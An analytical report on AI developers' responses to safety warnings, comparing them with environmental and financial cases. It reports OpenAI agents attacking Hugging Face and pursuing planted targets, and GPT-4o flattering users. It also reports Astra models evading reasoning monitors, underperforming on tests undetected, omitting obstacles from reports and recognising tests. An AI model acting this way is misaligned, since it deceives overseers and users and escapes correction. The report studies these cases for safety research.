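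In September the heads of several developers called publicly for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Most of the competition experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what was allowed. The legal risk is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it would not have stopped any one company from monitoring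 its own tests.

### Outside investigators and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack, but on limited terms. Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents had done, and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could describe those terms. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked.

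Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. But their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They could explain in detail how the agents behaved in July, but not why staff let the test continue in June or what happened to the employees' emails. Those questions matter more for understanding how OpenAI handles warnings, and the answers still come mainly from OpenAI and from people who spoke to reporters.

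In late July, METR had already asked AI companies to do more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It urged them to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since investigators may see trade secrets or unpatched security flaws. But the same limits can hide negligence, and readers of the published report cannot tell whether they do.

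On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

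The public evidence is not enough to decide between them. A company can enforce valid confidentiality rules selectively against people who cause trouble, and an employee can break such a rule for good reasons. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may deter other staff from raising concerns, as worry about careers may have done at the IMF before 2008. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, executives will hear fewer false alarms and correct warnings, and will not know how many of each they have missed.

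### California's lawsuit and the White House deadlines

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court had not ruled by early December. Earlier warnings are important to such a claim because they can be evidence of what the company knew. The emails could hurt OpenAI more than METR's report because OpenAI's own staff sent them, about the company's own tests, and got a reply.

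A judge or jury, like Fischhoff's students, will find it hard to ignore the outcome. A fair judgment would depend on whether the risk justified better monitoring in the spring, given everything else executives were hearing then. If OpenAI loses, developers will expect to pay for more of the harm they cause to others, which lowers their action threshold. But managers could also respond to the case by discouraging written warnings, because it is harder to prove in court that someone raised a concern if nobody wrote it down.

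The federal government relied on voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, the day the Times published its account of the emails. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

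These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because the test is whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. For the 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues had to search for public evidence company by company. How much the auditors can learn will depend on the terms on which they are hired. An auditor allowed to read staff complaints and the replies could find out whether executives now handle such emails differently. The outside investigators in August had no mandate to ask about this.

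## How AI developers responded to other warnings

OpenAI tightened its practices in July 2026, after its agents had harmed another company. On at least five other occasions, a developer held back a model or added safeguards to it because of a harm the model had not yet caused.

| Model | Decision | What the developer feared | What it did | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Released only a small version | Nine months later |
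| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Help with making biological or chemical weapons | Added stricter safeguards | At once |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Gave access only to selected organisations | Safer version about two months later |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Cyberattacks, by users or by the model itself | Slowed development and added safeguards | 27 days later |
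| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Unauthorised actions by the model | Withheld it | Successor 50 days later |

### GPT-2

In February 2018, 26 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, published a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. They suggested that developers consider sharing some of their work less openly. A year later OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, and released one less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam in bulk.

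OpenAI released larger versions of the model in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. But its research partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and its partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10. The next largest version, which was already public, had scored 6.72, so there was little left to gain by withholding the full model. Two recent graduates of Brown University had also built a model of the same size in August, with about $50,000 worth of computing.

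OpenAI lost little by the delay, since it was not selling GPT-2. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the critics were right, because the delay may have helped prevent it, or the model may have been too weak to be useful for it. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its much stronger later models, though with little apparent effect on the public. The warning described a real kind of misuse, but it was probably several years early.

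### Claude Opus 4

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Anthropic's safety framework required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any of its earlier models crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 did, so it adopted the safeguards as a precaution.

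The safeguards included filters that check users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous biology and chemistry, and stronger protection against theft of the model weights. An earlier version of the filters had raised the computing cost of running a model by about 24%. But eight days before the release, Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet by no longer covering theft by sophisticated insiders.

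It is hard to say whether the safeguards prevented anything, because biological attacks are so rare that one would have been unlikely in the following year even without the safeguards. The decision is easier to defend on the grounds that the possible loss was enormous and the filters affected few ordinary users.

OpenAI soon made similar decisions. It warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach the High threshold for biology, and gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July. In December it gave the same warning about cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, the best score by an OpenAI model on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The forecast came true within about two months, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. OpenAI still disagreed with outside experts about which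 safeguards its own rules required.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, described that release as "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, August 2026).

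Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model, although the selected organisations could still use it. A restricted release can also advertise how powerful a model is, as critics complained about GPT-2. The danger was better established than it had been with GPT-2, because Anthropic's model was finding real flaws in widely used software.

How much the head start helped depends on how quickly maintainers could fix the flaws. Two months would have been enough for the fast-moving Linux security teams, but probably too short for many of the maintainers who received reports in bulk.

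### The slowdown of Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its safety framework defines this threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and that it was monitoring all Astra agents during training and testing.

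Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the decision came less than a month after it, so the decision cannot be credited entirely to OpenAI's tests.

Further tests supported the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of an operating system. OpenAI now rated the model Critical.

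OpenAI had meanwhile trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick models into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

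OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It had not given a release date beforehand, so the length of the delay is unknown. For the imaginary developer whose new model adds $5 billion to annual revenue, a 27-day delay would cost about $370 million. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every customer's use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

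The same overview also reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI points out that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests and that Astra broke fewer rules overall, but monitoring was still becoming less reliable while the company was relying on it more.

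The slowdown was also milder than a reader of the framework might have expected. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would "halt further development" when a model reached Critical, until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. In August it stopped only some of the work on Astra, and on 28 August, four days before confirming the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI could reply that the rule did not apply until the rating was confirmed, and that it had the safeguards ready by then. Even on that reading, a judgment of "cannot rule out" led to much less than a full halt.

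### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence on hard tasks had also led agents to attack Hugging Face, so this time OpenAI reacted to a similar tendency before releasing the model.

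NPR described the decision as a delay, whereas *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. The difference became less important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the new model was cheaper for software developers to use, and that its stricter cyber safeguards might hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI gave up the income from an improved model for at most 50 days, during which it continued to sell GPT-6 Astra.

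OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as its strongest yet, but the model's own behaviour had not clearly improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI found that the new model was easier to trick into helping with dangerous requests, and partly fixed this by adjusting what it would refuse.

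Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, so they do not show how far OpenAI had corrected the withheld model's faults. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is generally critical of developers' precautions, thinks GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often. If so, its perfect record on the planted targets may be partly due to that.

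### Flattery by ChatGPT

In two other cases, the developer acted only after the harm was public. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported that language models tended to repeat users' opinions back to them, and that larger models did so more. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found a likely reason. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes rate a flattering answer above a correct one.

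On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise almost anything. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The harm came about much as the research had described. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well in formal tests, users in a small trial liked the new version, and none of the tests a model had to pass measured flattery. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to overrule the testers.

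The comment "slightly off" was a sign rather than a warning, and a company that delayed every update over such comments would release very few. The failure to test for flattery is harder to excuse, because researchers had published ways to measure it more than two years earlier.

OpenAI added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the other results were good. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported significant progress in "minimizing sycophancy", with flattering replies falling from 14.5% to under 6% on one test. Many users disliked the change. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but after protests it restored the old model for paying customers within days and kept it available until February 2026.

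Flattery as extreme as that of April 2025 has not returned, but milder flattery is still common. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. A company that reduces flattery takes away something many of its customers enjoy.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its Grok chatbot an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. That month, consumer groups asked US regulators to investigate. Civil-society groups, including the Midas Project, warned that the company was very close to causing a flood of fake sexual images of real people.

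That step came in late December, when xAI's social network, X, let users ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked it to sexualise pictures of women, and some asked it to sexualise pictures of children. Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

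On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

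The harm recurred almost immediately, though mostly out of public view. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, and told it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later in the month.

This was a clear and specific warning that came true within five months. xAI could have acted on it without a scientific breakthrough or a long delay, since rival companies already blocked most such requests. Companies repaired faults that were easy to fix after the audits of face-analysis software. xAI probably did not do the same because it was selling the permissive mode as an attraction, so a repair would have removed part of the product. The letters did not lead to changes, and government pressure led only to incomplete ones.

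### The safety frameworks

Neither flattery nor Grok's images would have triggered a typical safety framework, because developers wrote them for catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. These conditions keep attention on the worst dangers, but they exclude harms that affect many people a little at a time.

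Anthropic published the first of the frameworks in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. OpenAI followed that December, promising not to release a model still rated High risk after safeguards, and to stop developing one still rated Critical. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish their own frameworks, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

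The first of these promises were cheap to make, because in 2023 no model was close to the limits.

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025 to say that it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

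The reasoning behind the clause follows from the action threshold. In the earlier example, a delay costing $1.25 billion was worthwhile if the chance of a $10 billion harm was above one in eight. If rivals' models would cause three quarters of that harm anyway, the delay prevents only $2.5 billion of it, and the threshold rises to one in two. But every developer can make the same calculation about the others. If each lowers its safeguards to just above its weakest rival's, they can all end up with much less protection than any of them wanted. OpenAI's conditions slow this process, but the company itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its statements about Astra in August and September 2026.

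The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks and left it to the company's ordinary rules on product use. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Another safety researcher told the magazine that the change was reasonable because persuasion is difficult to test before release. Ten days after the revision, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT so flattering. The old category was about changing people's beliefs and would probably not have caught this, but the episode shows that a model can influence people harmfully without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

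In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections. In its new framework, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic warned that models might soon improve themselves and called for a global pause.

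The two positions are consistent, because a global pause would also bind the competitors that Anthropic was worried about. But Anthropic already knew about competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. By 2026, its models were much more capable, and keeping the promise was much more likely to hurt its business. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic had learned that a pause by one company would be useless or had found a good argument for avoiding an expensive pause.

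AI developers' conduct did not simply follow their promises. Anthropic restricted Mythos two months after withdrawing the commitment to pause. OpenAI slowed work on Astra under a framework that already had the clause about rivals. A weaker written promise may still make a difference in a harder case, such as when a developer would have to wait a year while a rival caught up.

### The AI Safety Index

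The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, regularly grades developers on safety. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. All the companies did worst on preventing a loss of control over very capable AI.

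The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels. They called this "moving the goalposts".

The institute has long argued for drastic action against AI risk, and in 2023 it organised a well-known call for a six-month pause, so it is not a neutral judge. Several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. People with those views are likely to grade severely and to treat any move away from a promise to pause as a step backwards. The grades also rest largely on what companies publish, and four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so a company can score badly for disclosing little. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and adapt their models, because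 their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks. The change is clear in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI's pause commitment is more fairly described as weakened than dropped, since the 2025 version still included a halt at the Critical level.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He noted that five had answered it, though almost none had shown interest at first. Companies give up little by answering a questionnaire, so their participation is weak evidence that the index changes conduct. OpenAI did slow its work on Astra about a month later, but the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's own test results explain that decision much better.

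### Developers' own tests and outsiders' warnings

In these cases, developers may appear to act only on their own measurements. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 and both of OpenAI's decisions about Astra models followed internal tests or concerns. The warnings about Grok and much of the research on flattery came from outsiders, and the developers involved did not act until the harm was public.

The public record would show developers acting on a larger share of internal warnings than outside ones even if they treated both alike. Suppose a company receives 50 warnings from its own staff and 50 from outsiders, and acts on ten of each. It announces eight of the ten internal cases because they make it look responsible, and reporters discover two of the 40 internal warnings it ignored. Outsiders usually publish their warnings, so suppose all 50 of theirs are public. The company then appears to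 have acted on 80% of internal warnings and 20% of outside ones, although it acted on 20% of both.

OpenAI had good reasons to want its caution known. Politicians and the public were pressing the industry to be more careful, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have chosen when to confirm it, but it could still choose how to describe it.

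This problem affects some evidence less. Developers publish a safety report, or *system card*, with most major models, and these reports include unfavourable results about models that the company released anyway. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, though still rarely. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out obstacles. OpenAI released all three with additional safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the Hugging Face attack, but without some of its usual safeguards, so the attack does not prove the release was a mistake.

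An unfavourable measurement was therefore not enough to stop a release. The companies write these reports themselves and might never write one for a model they quietly abandoned, so the reports may leave out some caution as well as some neglect. But they rule out the simple version of the first explanation, that a developer holds back a release whenever its own tests find a problem.

Outsiders also had more influence than the list of episodes suggests. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. Unlike the groups that wrote to xAI, the government could cause problems for a company that refused. Outside researchers also helped decide what developers measure. Research on flattery already existed in April 2025, but OpenAI did not require a test for it until after the update went wrong. A high flattery score in a later release would be recorded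 as OpenAI's own measurement, even though outsiders identified the problem first.

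## What separated the warnings that were acted on

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 against a danger that had never occurred, while xAI still let Grok sexualise photographs of real people months after campaigners had warned about it. Comparing such cases across AI, the environment and finance is a rough way to test why people act on some warnings and not others.

In the table, "partly acted on" means that somebody paid in time for a much smaller measure than the warning called for. A substitute is any way to continue most of the activity more safely, such as a different propellant in a spray can or a filter on a chatbot.

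| Warning | Acted on before damage | Who bore the cost of acting | Substitute | Who had to act | Trigger agreed in advance | Measurable, repeatable evidence | Who warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in US spray cans, 1974 | Yes | CFC makers | Yes | One government | No | Partly | Outside scientists |
| CFCs worldwide, 1985 | Yes | CFC makers, then all buyers | Not yet for main uses | Many governments | No | Yes | Outside scientists, then DuPont's own |
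| Lead in petrol, 1925 | No | Oil and additive companies | Yes | One government | No | No | Outside scientists |
| Northern cod, 1989 | Partly | Fishing towns | No | One minister | Yes | Yes | The government's scientists |
| Global warming, 1988 | Partly | Producers and users of fossil fuels | Partly | Most governments | No | Yes | Government and university scientists |
| Private derivatives, 1998 | No | Large banks | Partly | Congress and several regulators | No | No | Head of a small regulator |
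| Bankers' bonuses, 2005 | No | Bankers and fund managers | Yes | Many regulators or banks | No | No | Chief economist of the IMF |
| Indian property loans, 2004 | Yes | Banks and property developers | Yes | One central bank | No | Partly | Head of the central bank |
| Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, 2025 | Yes | The developer | Yes | One company | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Grok and sexualised images, 2025 | No | The developer | Yes | One company | No | Yes | Campaign groups |
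| Unmonitored tests at OpenAI, 2026 | No | The developer | Yes | One company | No | Yes | Two employees |
| GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, 2026 | Yes | The developer | Partly | One company | Yes | Yes | The developer |

Some of these codes are debatable. Canada's minister cut the cod quota by much less than the scientists advised, so that case could also be coded "no". The Hugging Face attack was partly responsible for the slowdown of Astra.

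Five of the twelve warnings led to costly action in time, before anyone had proved them right. This is partly true by definition, because action counted as in time only if it came before the main harm. For the Indian loans, Claude Opus 4 and Astra, nobody knows still whether the harm would have happened without the action.

### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy collected cases of ignored experts and used them to create a checklist called the Cassandra coefficient. In a talk for Big Think, Clarke describes its four parts: the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. The warner to listen to is a recognised expert who works from data, feels personally responsible and has typically never predicted a disaster before. Decision-makers tend to ignore such people when nobody is clearly responsible for the problem, when they have other plans, or when they can't understand the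 science. Issues that are complex, enormous or unprecedented are easier to dismiss. Clarke is more inclined to believe the warner if critics reject the warning without finding fault with the data.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* applied the checklist's 24 criteria to one of the book's own cases, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Harry Markopolos had reported the fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times. Ten criteria supported his warning, eight clearly did not and six were unclear. The reviewer, a professional investor, concluded that the checklist would have given the warning a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might score it differently, but that would mean the result depends on who fills in the checklist.

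The checklist also combines two questions, whether a warner is right and whether people will ignore the warning. Scattered responsibility makes people more likely to ignore a warning, but it is not evidence that the danger is real, because officials also ignore unfounded warnings.

The warners' personal qualities hardly separate the cases in the table, because nearly all the warners were experts. The ban on CFC spray cans is the best counterexample to the checklist's account of resistance. No one had seen spray cans damage the atmosphere before, few politicians could follow the chemistry, and the warning's main critics sold the product, yet the ban took effect within four years. Paul Ehrlich had most of the qualities Clarke looks for, but the mass starvation he predicted never came.

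A checklist based on warnings whose outcomes are known needs testing on warnings that are still unresolved. Clarke and Eddy applied theirs to current warnings, including one by the climate scientist James Hansen about rapidly rising seas. At an event covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that sea level could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. A 6-metre rise would now require about 25 centimetres a year to happen by 2050, or about 12 centimetres a year to happen by 2075. The sea is rising by about half a centimetre a year. Hansen expects the rise to accelerate, so his warning could still prove right, but the evidence so far does not favour the checklist.

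### Persuasion

Researchers who study warnings of war blame the audience less. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why some warnings persuade foreign-policy makers and others don't. Their book compares three governments and three international organisations and examines four conflicts in depth, including the Rwandan genocide of 1994. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter of the book, finds no actual warning in most of the sources cited by the many writers who call Rwanda a plain case of leaders ignoring plentiful warnings. It suggests that people who knew the genocide had happened read warnings into reports that had been ambiguous at the time.

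According to *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020), officials listen most to people they already know and trust. They are also more likely to listen if the warner has a good record, understands what they care about, shares their broad political outlook and is willing to take professional risks. The warning should spell out the likely consequences and recommend something the official can do that day. A warning can also come too early to help someone already dealing with several crises, Chiara De Franco writes in an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022).

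Recent experience also affects whether governments act on a warning. Meyer thinks fresh memories of the war in Kosovo helped persuade governments to act against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001. In early 2020, many European officials were thinking of flu, and some remembered criticism that Britain had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009.

This is the most direct explanation of how vindication could change conduct, since a warning that has come true gives people a recent case to reason from. It fits OpenAI, which became much more cautious after the Hugging Face attack. But people also have to draw the right lesson from such a case. Many American regulators, for example, took the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management as evidence that the private market could cope.

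The 1989 cod quota is the hardest case to explain as a failure of persuasion, because ministers said they were protecting jobs and did not say they disbelieved their scientists. Better communication would not have given the fishing towns another source of income.

The explanation also risks being circular, because anyone can call a warning unpersuasive once it has failed. Most of Meyer's conditions avoid this. For example, a researcher could check whether a warner knew the minister without first finding out what the minister did. Meyer also accepts that warnings may sometimes fail mainly because leaders cannot deal with uncomfortable advice.

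### What companies stand to lose

In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume, Le Menestrel and Rode give a simpler reason why companies ignore warnings. In virtually all the cases they reviewed, companies expected to profit by carrying on. A company that maximises profit takes account of harm to other people only if the harm might lead to lawsuits, new rules or a damaged reputation.

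They also had the means to prolong the argument. By the late 1990s it was beyond doubt that the legal exposure limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, did not protect workers. The producer Brush Wellman nevertheless started more research and organised a conference that called for further study before any new limit was set.

Le Menestrel and Rode mention a few industries that gained from precaution. Oyster farmers in Arcachon, on the French coast, strongly supported restrictions on TBT, a poison in boat paint that they feared would harm their oysters. Beekeepers fought the pesticide Gaucho. Such cases suggest that a warning is more likely to be acted on when ignoring it would cost some business money.

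Changes in what was profitable explain more about which warnings were acted on than the profit motive alone, which was present in nearly all the cases. DuPont began to support limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell expensive substitutes. The profit motive alone doesn't explain why xAI's rivals blocked most requests to sexualise photographs, since they could also have attracted customers by allowing them.

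Outside AI, most of the decisions in the table were also up to governments or regulators. Indian banks disliked the rules on property lending as much as American banks disliked the idea of regulating derivatives, but the Indian banks had to comply because Reddy could impose the rules without anyone else's agreement.

### Cost and substitutes

Having a substitute made almost no difference to whether people acted on the warnings in the table, though it should make acting much easier. People acted in time on three of the seven warnings for which a substitute existed, and on two of the other five. Refiners had an alternative to lead in 1925, and xAI could have used the same kinds of filters as its rivals, but neither acted in time. Governments agreed to halve CFC consumption when alternatives for the main uses were still years away.

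The size of the sacrifice matters more. None of the five warnings that people acted on in time required the decision-maker to give up a main source of income for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its new safeguards straight away, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and India's banks kept lending. Acting on the cod warning, by contrast, would have required a cut that put whole towns out of work.

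OpenAI's unmonitored tests are the best counterexample. The company could probably have extended its existing monitors to a few risky tests cheaply, but it did so only after the attack, when it also accepted much more expensive measures. By then executives had a much clearer idea of the damage that unmonitored tests could do, though the remedy was no cheaper than before.

Officials often wait for an estimate of the possible loss before they act, but the European Environment Agency finds that such estimates have often been far too low. Getting rid of CFCs, for example, had larger benefits than people first thought, because the gases also warm the climate.

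### Triggers

Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets people decide what counts as danger before they know what they would have to give up to respond. In the table, decision-makers acted in time on two of the three warnings that had a trigger and three of the nine that didn't have one. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

But the developers wrote those triggers themselves and could change them, as Anthropic did shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. They may also have chosen thresholds they expected would not be too burdensome. A trigger is more useful when ignoring it has serious consequences for the decision-maker. Canada's scientists applied a rule for setting the cod quota, but the minister was free to set a higher quota.

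### Why a race might continue after a disaster

When there is a rival, even an obvious danger can seem like a poor reason to wait. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human intellectual work. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to two companies.

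Let V be the value of a safe AGI, S the share of that value that goes to whoever comes second, and I the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a player compares them:

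Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

If S is below one half, leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however bad the disaster would be. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. If V lies between the two thresholds, a player prefers to deploy first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger D widens it by raising the upper threshold without changing the lower one.

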